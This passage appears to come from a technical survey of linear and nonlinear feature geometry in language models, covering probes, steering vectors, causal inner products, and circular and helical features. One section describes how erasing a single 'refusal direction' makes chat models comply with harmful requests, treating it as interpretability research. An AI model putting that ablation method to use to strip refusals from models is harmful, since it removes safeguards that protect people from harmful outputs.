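The architecture determines a minimum set of changes that researchers must permit, and this set differs from one place in the model to another. If two sets of weights compute exactly the same function, a quantity that differs between them is a property of the weights, not of the function.

For gated neurons, the architecture permits the stretch in the example. Doubling a neuron's input vector u and halving its output vector w leaves the model's output unchanged but alters angles between directions in the space of neurons. These angles therefore depend partly on how training happened to scale each neuron.

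Yao and colleagues work through the case of attention. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at each position, and its attention scores are dot products of queries with keys. Doubling the first coordinate of every key and halving the first coordinate of every query leaves all the scores the same. But two keys that were at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. RoPE, a common method of encoding word positions, rules out some of these changes but still allows different pairs of coordinates to have different scales, so cosines between keys remain arbitrary.

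KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so two models that give identical answers could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues object to explaining KeyDiff's success by geometry that the model's function doesn't determine, though they don't dispute that the method works. They propose instead measuring how much the attention scores would change if one key replaced another.

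Angles are more reliable in the residual stream, where the familiar change that leaves the model's output the same is a rotation, and rotations preserve angles. They become doubtful again at the end of the model, where each word's score is the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. Park and colleagues show that any reversible linear change to the word vectors can be undone by a matching change to the context vectors. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it doesn't determine which version of the angles the model ends up with.

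Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about the model we actually have. But they reply that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from those angles has to show that they stay stable across training runs. A researcher can also rescue almost any claim by permitting fewer changes, but the claim is then weaker because it holds in fewer descriptions.

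### The refusal direction as two objects

Chat models usually decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the cause in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They did this at several layers and token positions, and kept the vector r that worked best on a separate set of instructions. Write r̂ for r divided by its own length. They then used the vector in two ways:

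adding: h becomes h + r, at the layer where they found r

erasing: h becomes h − (r̂ · h) r̂, at every layer

Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga. Erasing r̂ made them much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Adding r treats it as a displacement, with a length and a sign, while erasing r uses only its line through the origin. If we double r, adding it shifts the activations twice as far, but erasing it has the same effect as before because r̂ doesn't change. If we reverse the sign of r, adding it pushes the activations away from refusal, and erasing it still has the same effect. Yao and colleagues consider both operations valid, but say the combined conclusion is stronger than either experiment establishes.

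Every displacement determines a line, so the erasing and adding experiments concern the same line. "A single direction" describes the erasing experiment well, but it leaves out the length of the displacement, which is needed to repeat the result of the adding experiment. Arditi and colleagues noted that the vector's direction and magnitude are both meaningful.

Erasing a direction also depends on which vectors count as perpendicular. If h = (3, 1) and r = (1, 1), erasing r from h leaves (1, −1), and stretching the first axis by 2 then gives (2, −1). If we stretch first, h becomes (6, 1) and r becomes (2, 1), and erasing leaves (0.8, −1.6). Adding r gives the same result before or after the stretch. For rotations of the residual stream, the order doesn't matter for erasing either.

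Erasing sets the component along r̂ to zero, which makes sense only if zero means "no refusal". *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the result may not be a meaningful activation, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after erasure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) adds and erases refusal directions in much the same way, but presents this as a test of whether the directions are relevant, not as proof that they mediate refusal.

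### What would make each claim false

The claim of a constant displacement is false for a feature if the steps between paired inputs point in clearly different directions, as they do for some relations. Lee and colleagues report that Park and colleagues found a common direction in Llama 2 7B for relations including gender, plurals and capital cities, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts.

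Readability is false if the best linear probe's error on new inputs exceeds the tolerance. The inputs must be new because a linear probe can fit almost any labels when it has few training examples. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 4,000 points in general position however we label them. With enough data, a failed probe is strong evidence against readability, since training searches over all possible weight vectors.

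Control is harder to refute. A steering vector fails if it works no better than a random vector of the same length, or if it changes other features too. But another vector might have worked, and studies usually don't search over all vectors the way training a probe does. The claim becomes testable once it specifies how to obtain the vector, for example by subtracting two averages. Sakata and colleagues' result for Qwen3 14B is evidence only against control by the vectors they used.

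The weighted-sum claim is trivially true unless it limits the sum, because any activation vector is a weighted sum of the coordinate axes, with its own entries as the weights. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) adds the necessary limits. It assumes a fixed list of M feature vectors, of which each input uses at most K, with no negative weights. It also requires the vectors to be distinct enough that the activation determines the weights.

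They prove from this that the list is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. Describing every activation exactly with a shorter list would require at least doubling the number of vectors allowed per input. They compare choosing the list to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could save a word by calling the scene a "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

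The theory also implies that sparse autoencoders of limited size should find the most common features first and keep them as they grow, provided that researchers choose the number of active directions well. Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

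- Many directions in a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one. Of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096, 72.6% did so in one model and 69.4% in the other.
- Autoencoders trained on different texts should share directions. Between 26% and 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
- Large autoencoders should contain both broad features and their narrower versions, such as words starting with "a" and words starting with "ab". On average, the two largest sizes recovered both kinds best.

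Many researchers would have expected these predictions to fail, because earlier experiments had found that autoencoders of different sizes split features differently. In one of the models, the feature for words starting with "a" did become harder to find as the autoencoders grew, but it returned at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active directions as the largest ones, which suggests that the training settings caused it.

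Still, it isn't clear what result would have refuted the theory. The proof guarantees that a certain number of features will reappear, but that number depends on an unknown constant, so the theory doesn't predict 70% any more than 40%. Stable directions could also partly reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned, although the low scores for principal components suggest this isn't the whole explanation. The matches don't depend entirely on angles, since 59.7% and 66.4% still reappeared at every larger size when Peng and colleagues compared directions by the inputs that activate them.

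## What has been proved about linear structure and when it appears

Evidence of linear structure is older than large language models. The regular steps between word embeddings that researchers noticed in 2013 let them solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "France is to Paris as Spain is to …", they computed

v(Paris) − v(France) + v(Spain)

and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result, which was "Madrid". The method works when the step from a country to its capital is nearly the same vector for every country.

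How well it works depends heavily on the questions. In the comparison that Lee and colleagues cite, for example, GloVe did far worse on BATS, the larger collection of analogies. So we need to explain both why such regular steps arise at all and why they arise for some relations and not others.

### The last step of a language model

The main proofs concern the last step of a language model. By then the model has turned the context x, which is the text so far, into a final vector λ(x). It also stores a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. (These "words" are really tokens.) The probability that y comes next is

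P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)) over all words y′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This function is called the softmax. If we compare two words, Z(x) cancels:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The log-odds between two words are always a linear function of the context vector. This is true even of unrelated words like "queen" and "carburetor", so it isn't evidence that the model represents concepts as directions. Evidence of that would require many pairs of words to share one direction.

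### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

Park and colleagues specify a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in that concept and nothing else. For male→female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". The concept has a direction γ_G among the word vectors if the difference within every pair is a positive multiple of γ_G. Putting this into the formula above gives

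log-odds of the female word over the male word = k × λ(x) · γ_G

where the positive number k can vary from pair to pair. A vector that we get from displacements between words therefore also works as a linear probe on contexts.

Steering requires a second vector. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, so that every combination of their values exists. Gender and language are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't become Russian and stay French. A steering vector λ_G for gender should raise the odds of female words and leave every separable concept alone. If γ_F is the direction for English→French, this means

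λ_G · γ_G > 0 and λ_G · γ_F = 0

and the second condition must hold for every other separable concept too. Suppose a model has these four word vectors:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

Here γ_G is (1, 0) and γ_F is (1, 1). Adding γ_G to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it does the same for "roi" over "king", which pushes the model towards French. Adding (1, −1) instead changes only the gender, because its dot product is 1 with γ_G and 0 with γ_F.

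### The causal inner product

To find λ_G directly, a researcher would need pairs of prompts that change the odds of gender and nothing else, and such pairs are hard to find. Park and colleagues get it from the word vectors instead, by changing how they measure angles. Training doesn't determine the angles between word vectors, as they had shown, so they were free to choose a measure that suits the purpose. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. If one exists, and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it converts each concept's probe into its steering vector. The version they use is

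⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

λ_G = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_G

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. Using this inner product amounts to whitening the space, which means stretching it until the word vectors vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

For the four words above, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the inverse by γ_G gives (4, −4), which is the correct steering vector apart from its length. Multiplying the inverse by γ_F gives (0, 4), which changes the language without changing the gender.

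The example works exactly because every combination of gender and language occurs once. For a real model, Park and colleagues assume that when a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any separable concept. The proof also needs as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. It still leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without a principled reason. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, suspected gaps in the proofs' assumptions. Bau's lab makes a similar correction using the covariance of a layer's inputs, and Bau asked whether the two corrections are the same.

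### Tests on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each. They averaged the vector differences between the paired words for each concept, leaving out one pair at a time, and checked whether the left-out pair's difference pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the left-out pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did.

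The direction for French→Spanish also separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the direction for male→female did not. Steering by adding λ_G to the context vectors of prompts such as "Long live the" raised "queen" relative to "king" without raising the capitalized "King". With enough strength, "queen" became the most likely next word. For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word became "woman".

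Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. In Llama 2 they were also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, which surprised Park and colleagues. In Gemma 2B, a smaller model from Google, they were nearly perpendicular only under the causal inner product.

### Nearly perpendicular by default

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and to hierarchies of concepts. They predict, for example, that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

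*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening produces such right angles whether or not the concepts mean anything. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. The critics found much the same geometry when they ran the original code on categories filled with random objects, and again when they replaced the model's word vectors with random, untrained ones. Words for joy also came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

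A small example shows how this happens for hierarchies. Give six tokens, a to f, perpendicular vectors of length 1. Invent a category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c, and represent it by their average, m = (a + b + c)/3. Then m · a and m · m are both 1/3, so

m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The step from "blegg" to its member a is perpendicular to "blegg", as the theory predicts for real hierarchies, but the category is meaningless.

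Park and colleagues could reply that they ran a control, comparing the real vectors for concepts in WordNet, a database of word meanings, with shuffled ones. But Lee and colleagues consider a contrast with random vectors nearly automatic. In the example, replacing a with d, which isn't a blegg, gives m · (d − m) = 0 − 1/3. The prediction fails for d simply because m has nonzero length, so the control doesn't show that the model represents the real hierarchy.

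The objection does not undermine the alignment of word pairs or the test on Wikipedia passages. If the word vectors were random, a left-out pair would be nearly perpendicular to the average of the others, and in Llama 2 it clearly wasn't. The steering test adds less evidence than it seems to, because the vector enters just before the final dot product. The change in log-odds between "queen" and "king" therefore equals the steering strength times ⟨γ_G, γ(queen) − γ(king)⟩, which is essentially the alignment that the first test measured. The lack of an effect on "King" is another case of two nearly perpendicular vectors. There is thus good evidence that many concepts each have a consistent direction in the last layer, but little that the causal inner product captures how their meanings are related.

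Defining concepts by word pairs also limits which concepts the original theory covers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of words differs only in truthfulness, and that one pair can fit several concepts. The definition suits languages better because translations supply the pairs. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the framework to contrasts such as English→French.

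### Why training might produce shared directions

None of this explains why pairs of words share a direction. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, if models assign the same probabilities to text, a linear property of this kind holds in all of them or in none. That suggests looking for the cause in the probabilities a model has to learn.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, do this with a simplified picture of language that has a fixed number of yes/no concepts. Each possible next word stands for one complete setting of these concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The network has to learn the probability of each word given what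 the context settles, using the same softmax as before. The network has no layers, only a separate vector for each context and each word, which training can change freely.

Their first theorem is about contexts that leave a concept such as gender open. If in all such contexts the odds of the female word over the male word are the same whatever the other concepts are, then λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) equals λ · (γ(woman) − γ(man)) for each of these context vectors λ. The two differences must therefore agree in every direction that the context vectors span. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but it is strong, because in real text the odds of a female word depend on what the text is about. For dependent concepts, they prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

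The second theorem covers contexts that settle the concept, and it doesn't require matching odds. If the context settles that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero. The softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) indefinitely. Earlier research had shown that in problems like this, gradient descent turns the growing vector towards the direction that separates the two groups of examples by the widest possible margin. Here the groups are contexts that settle the gender as female and contexts that settle it as male. These groups are the same for every pair of words, so all the differences turn towards the same direction, and the cosine between any two of them approaches 1.

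The proof of the second theorem covers only the part of the training problem in which each context determines exactly one concept. It also holds the context vectors fixed, simplifies the loss, and describes the limit as training continues indefinitely. A further theorem, which lets the context vectors change too, shows that the differences between context vectors align with the differences between word vectors, provided that all the vectors start out perpendicular to one another and equal in length.

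Jiang and colleagues tested whether the rest of the problem behaves the same way by training small networks on 3 to 7 concepts with random dependencies among them. The average cosine between word differences for the same concept was at least 0.97 for each number of concepts, even though the odds didn't match. Llama 2 fits the theory more loosely. They compared the differences between its representations of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences with the 27 directions from word pairs. Matching concepts aligned better than unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

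### Last layers and middle layers

Both groups' proofs depend on the dot product in the model's last step. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers, and the network Jiang and colleagues analyze has none. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a model. Lee and colleagues cite a study of traits such as sycophancy, truthfulness and pessimism in a 28-layer model, where probes and steering vectors worked best at layer 15. The nonlinear representations in their survey come most often from the last layer.

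The softmax argument doesn't apply at layer 15, because later layers also take the activations there as input. A vector added at layer 15 stays in the residual stream and reaches the final dot product, where it has roughly the effect that the proofs describe. But it also changes the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers in between, generally in a nonlinear way. The proofs therefore don't establish whether a steering vector that works at layer 15 will have the same effect on every input.

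Lee and colleagues mention research on why middle layers often provide better representations in general, but they know of no established reason why these representations should be more linear, and they list this as an open problem. One suggestion is that networks tend to store information in a form that takes little computation to retrieve. This would fit more linear representations in the middle layers, since a neuron first takes a dot product with the residual stream and can read a linear feature in that one step. Lee and colleagues call the idea largely speculative.

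### Facts that often appear in the training data

Jiang and colleagues' theory also doesn't tell us which features of a real model will be linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the answer in the training data. They studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

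o ≈ W s + b

where s is a middle-layer vector for the subject, "Miles Davis", and o is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". They estimated W from eight examples by averaging how small changes in s affect o. They then used W to work out how to edit s so that the model would name another musician's instrument, and counted how often the edit succeeded.

This tests a different claim from the one about word pairs, because a relation has a matrix instead of a single direction. But it starts from a middle layer, where the proofs don't apply.

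Merullo and colleagues used 24 relations and three open models with public training data. For the two OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens of training text and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. They did this for eight stages of training. For GPT-J they had counts only for the data as a whole. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose subjects and objects had appeared together often enough:

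| Model | Average number of joint appearances needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

The number of times the subject and object appeared together had a correlation of 0.82 with the success of the edits, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. The timing of these joint appearances made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold after only 41 billion tokens were already very likely to have a good linear map, so longer training alone doesn't explain the maps.

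The connection is strong enough to estimate how often terms appear in a model's training data without seeing that data. Merullo and colleagues fitted a predictor on OLMo 7B and applied it to GPT-J. It used the quality of the linear maps to estimate how often an object appeared in the training data, and was within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor that used the model's confidence and accuracy instead. Individual estimates can still be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

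Merullo and colleagues don't conclude that frequency causes linear maps, because showing this would have required training models on altered data, which was too expensive. Frequent relations may also be simpler or more regular than rare ones. For eight commonsense relations, such as the color of a fruit's skin, the correlation was only 0.42, although counting how often two terms appear together is a less reliable measure of how often a text expresses this kind of relation. In 2026, Lee and colleagues still considered the question of cause open.

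A model can also recall facts accurately without a good linear map for them. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model recalls these facts.

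## Features that are not single directions

When a linear map fails, as it did for stars and their constellations, the failure doesn't show how the model stores the information instead. For a few features, researchers have found structures other than a single direction. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Some small recurrent networks record a token's position in a sequence as the length of a vector.

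### Irreducible features

Any two directions span a plane, so a two-dimensional feature is only interesting if it is more than two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define the difference. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector of d numbers to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the space so that this vector splits into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

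- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The inputs form a mixture of two groups that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of them. This happens if each breed of dog has its own direction, because a dog has only one breed.

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts, a and b, that are statistically independent, or shows that its distribution is a mixture with a lower-dimensional component. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the least information that a and b share under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fit into a narrow band across the space. An irreducible feature should have a high separability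 index and a low mixture index.

The scores are also needed because the strict definition always classifies seven exact points as a mixture, since a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the inputs and misses the rest. It therefore matters whether any points lie between the seven days on the circle.

### Why the days of the week need two dimensions

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day k at the angle 2πk/7 on a circle:

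h(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, neighboring days are about 51.4 degrees apart, and adding m days means rotating by m times that angle. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, and four days add 205.7. The total of 462.9 degrees is one full turn plus 102.9, which is Wednesday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

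A single direction can't represent the days of the week so that the same linear step always leads from one day to the next. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle with Monday at (1, 0), the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, but the next day's value should be −0.22 after Tuesday and 1 after Sunday. Tilting the direction slightly gives all seven days different values, but a linear step x → px + q still fails. Each value must return to itself after seven steps, which requires p⁷ = 1. The only real solution is p = 1, so seven steps add 7q. This must be zero, so q is zero and the value never changes from one day to the next.

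A linear probe can still detect any one day. For example, Monday has the value 1 on the first coordinate and no other day exceeds 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. But representing which day it is takes two dimensions if the network is to add days by a linear operation.

### How the circles were found and tested

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible multidimensional features by grouping similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. Because a sparse autoencoder uses only a few directions at a time, it needs many similar ones to cover a circle. The directions for one irreducible feature should therefore end up in the same group. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. This revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

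All three GPT-2 circles ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups for irreducibility. The weekday circle still had a mixture index of 0.475, meaning almost half of the inputs fitted into one narrow band, so it stands out only in comparison with the other groups.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models 49 weekday problems, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar problems about months. GPT-2 has the circles but solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems. Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143.

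In these two larger models, they fitted a plane in which the days formed a circle, moved the activation to the position of a different day, and replaced the part of the activation outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. In another test on Mistral 7B, they placed the activation at points throughout the plane, both inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. These interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that the models add days by rotating it.

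### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition has no cycle of seven, yet language models also seem to represent numbers with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modeled the activation vector for a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

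where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry is an ordinary line, and each value of T adds a circle that repeats after T numbers. With only one circle, the result would be a helix. The circle for T = 10 tracks the last digit: 37 is seven tenths of the way around, at the same place as 7 and 17. Adding 5 and 8 on this circle gives 1.3 turns, which ends at the position for 3. For T = 2, the sine is zero for every whole number and the cosine is 1 or −1, so whether a number is odd or even needs only one direction.

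To test the model, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation for the first number with the value that would belong to another, and measured how far the score of the other sum's answer rose:

| What they put in | Rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| the real activation vector | 8.34 |
| the fitted helix | 7.21 |
| the circles without the line | 6.83 |
| the nine main components of the activations | 6.13 |
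| a polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result isn't simply due to the helix being flexible enough to fit anything. The helix is still an incomplete account of numbers, because the main components did better for integer division, for multiplying by 1.5 and for solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by combining angles, using the same trigonometric identity as in Chan's example of modular addition, but they couldn't isolate that step.

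### Positions stored by length

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a different kind of structure in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores its memory in a single activation vector. The task was to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. Networks of every size tested learned to do this, with accuracies from 95% to 100%.

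The smallest networks give each token the same direction wherever it occurs and record its position by the length of the vector they add, rather than using the obvious linear solution of giving each position its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues call this length-based scheme an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

For example, suppose the memory is a single number, h = x1 + 0.5x2, where x1 and x2 are the first and second tokens and each is either 1 or −1.

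| x1 | x2 | h | h − x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose a network stores two tokens, x1 and x2, each either 1 or −1, as the single number h = x1 + 0.5x2. The sign of h gives x1. No threshold on h gives x2, because x2 is 1 when h is −0.5 or 1.5 but −1 when h is 0.5, which lies between them. Once the network has output x1, it can subtract x1 from h, and the sign of the remainder gives x2.

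Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by editing the memory and checking whether the network then repeated the intended new sequence. These are the success rates:

| Size of the memory vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighboring tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
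| A length for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two linear hypotheses fail completely for the smallest networks. An onion saves space in these networks because it needs only 30 directions, while separate directions for every token at every position would take about 300 in a memory of 48 or 64 numbers. The last row is harder to interpret, because edits by length also work on large networks that have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that such edits can imitate the way the larger networks store tokens. The evidence for onions in the small networks therefore depends on the failure of the linear edits as well as the success of the edits by length.

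### Curved features in the work of 2026

The strongest recent example comes from predicting where lines will break in text with a fixed line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, keeps count of the characters in a line. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of the variance in these averages took six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. A probe can succeed on a twisting curve if the curve keeps advancing in some direction, as a spiral staircase keeps rising.

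When they replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, even only within the six dimensions, the model changed its prediction of where the line would end. They also found that an attention head uses the curve to compare the current count i with the line width k by taking a dot product. If both were stored along a line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing as the count increases. If both lie on a circle, it is cos(θᵢ − θₖ), which is largest when the two match. The head rotates one curve so that the match occurs slightly before the end of the line. This rotation raises the cosine between matching counts and widths from at most about 0.25 in the residual stream to close to 1.

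The extra dimensions also help keep neighboring counts apart. If the model placed 150 counts along one line, it would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts, and the normalization step removes most of the benefit of long vectors.

Curves of this kind also matter for steering. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curves through the average activations for weekdays, months, ages and letters in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation along the weekday curve, the most likely answer changed from one day to the next in order, but when they moved it in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors. For ages, distances between the model's outputs had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the curve and 0.36 with straight-line distances.

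#### Whether anything lies between two days

A smooth curve through the points for the seven days of the week doesn't show that the positions between them mean anything. In Anthropic's research updates in 2024, Olah suggested that if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues saw a sign of this, since "very early" and "very late" moved a day's representation towards the previous or the next day.

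Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reached a different answer in *Spokes, not a Ring*, after examining the question in more detail. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}." and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy" moved the days about as much as clock times did. Moving a weekday halfway to the next one had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train. A displacement outside the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours.

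When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them. Wurgaft and colleagues may have seen smoother changes because of where they steered, since Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes at layer 28, near the output.

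If the days are seven separate states, the weekday circle is a mixture under the strict definition of irreducibility. A linear rule for the next day would still need two dimensions, because the argument about adding days doesn't depend on continuity. But the circle itself is weak evidence that the model uses such a rule. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that months form a circle in word embeddings if how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. A model could therefore learn the circle from the text even if it never calculates with it. The character count is better evidence because researchers have found both the curve and the computation that uses it.

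*Sky sphere representation in language models* reports a feature that forms a surface instead of a curve. In it, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded the positions of objects in the night sky from models with about 100 billion parameters. In the better cases, the median error was 12 to 21 degrees for objects left out of the fitting. They consider this the first curved irreducible feature of high dimension. It isn't yet known whether the models use the sphere.

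### Whether these cases refute the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues treat the circles, the onion and the helix as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Their version allows no exceptions, so the helix and the character count contradict it if the feature is the number itself. A defender could answer that the features are "the count is 41", "the count is 42" and so on, each with its own direction. As in the Othello case, the result depends on how the features are labelled. This answer preserves the hypothesis but leaves out the order of the counts, which the attention head uses. Smith's version allows a few exceptions, and it isn't clear how many there are. Engels and colleagues don't know why their search found so few interpretable multidimensional features.

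Olah replied to an earlier version of the paper by Engels and colleagues, titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. A circle can meet both of Olah's requirements for linearity, adding and scaling. Each point on the circle then defines a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray changes how strongly the feature is present, and moving to a different angle changes its meaning. One fixed property, such as Monday, still has a single direction that a probe can find. Engels and colleagues accept this and call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

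The evidence on the circles mostly fits Olah's definition. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found that the circle's radius reflected intensity, so the shape is more like a cone. Gupta and colleagues found that the regions around the seven days where the model is least sensitive to small changes extend outward from the circle like spokes. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues interpret the angle as the count and the length as the model's confidence in it. Olah's definition can accommodate the helix too, but the experiments replaced activations only with points on the helix, so they didn't test whether a longer vector means the same number more strongly.

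Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write this broader hypothesis as a sum:

h = f1(m1) + f2(m2) + …

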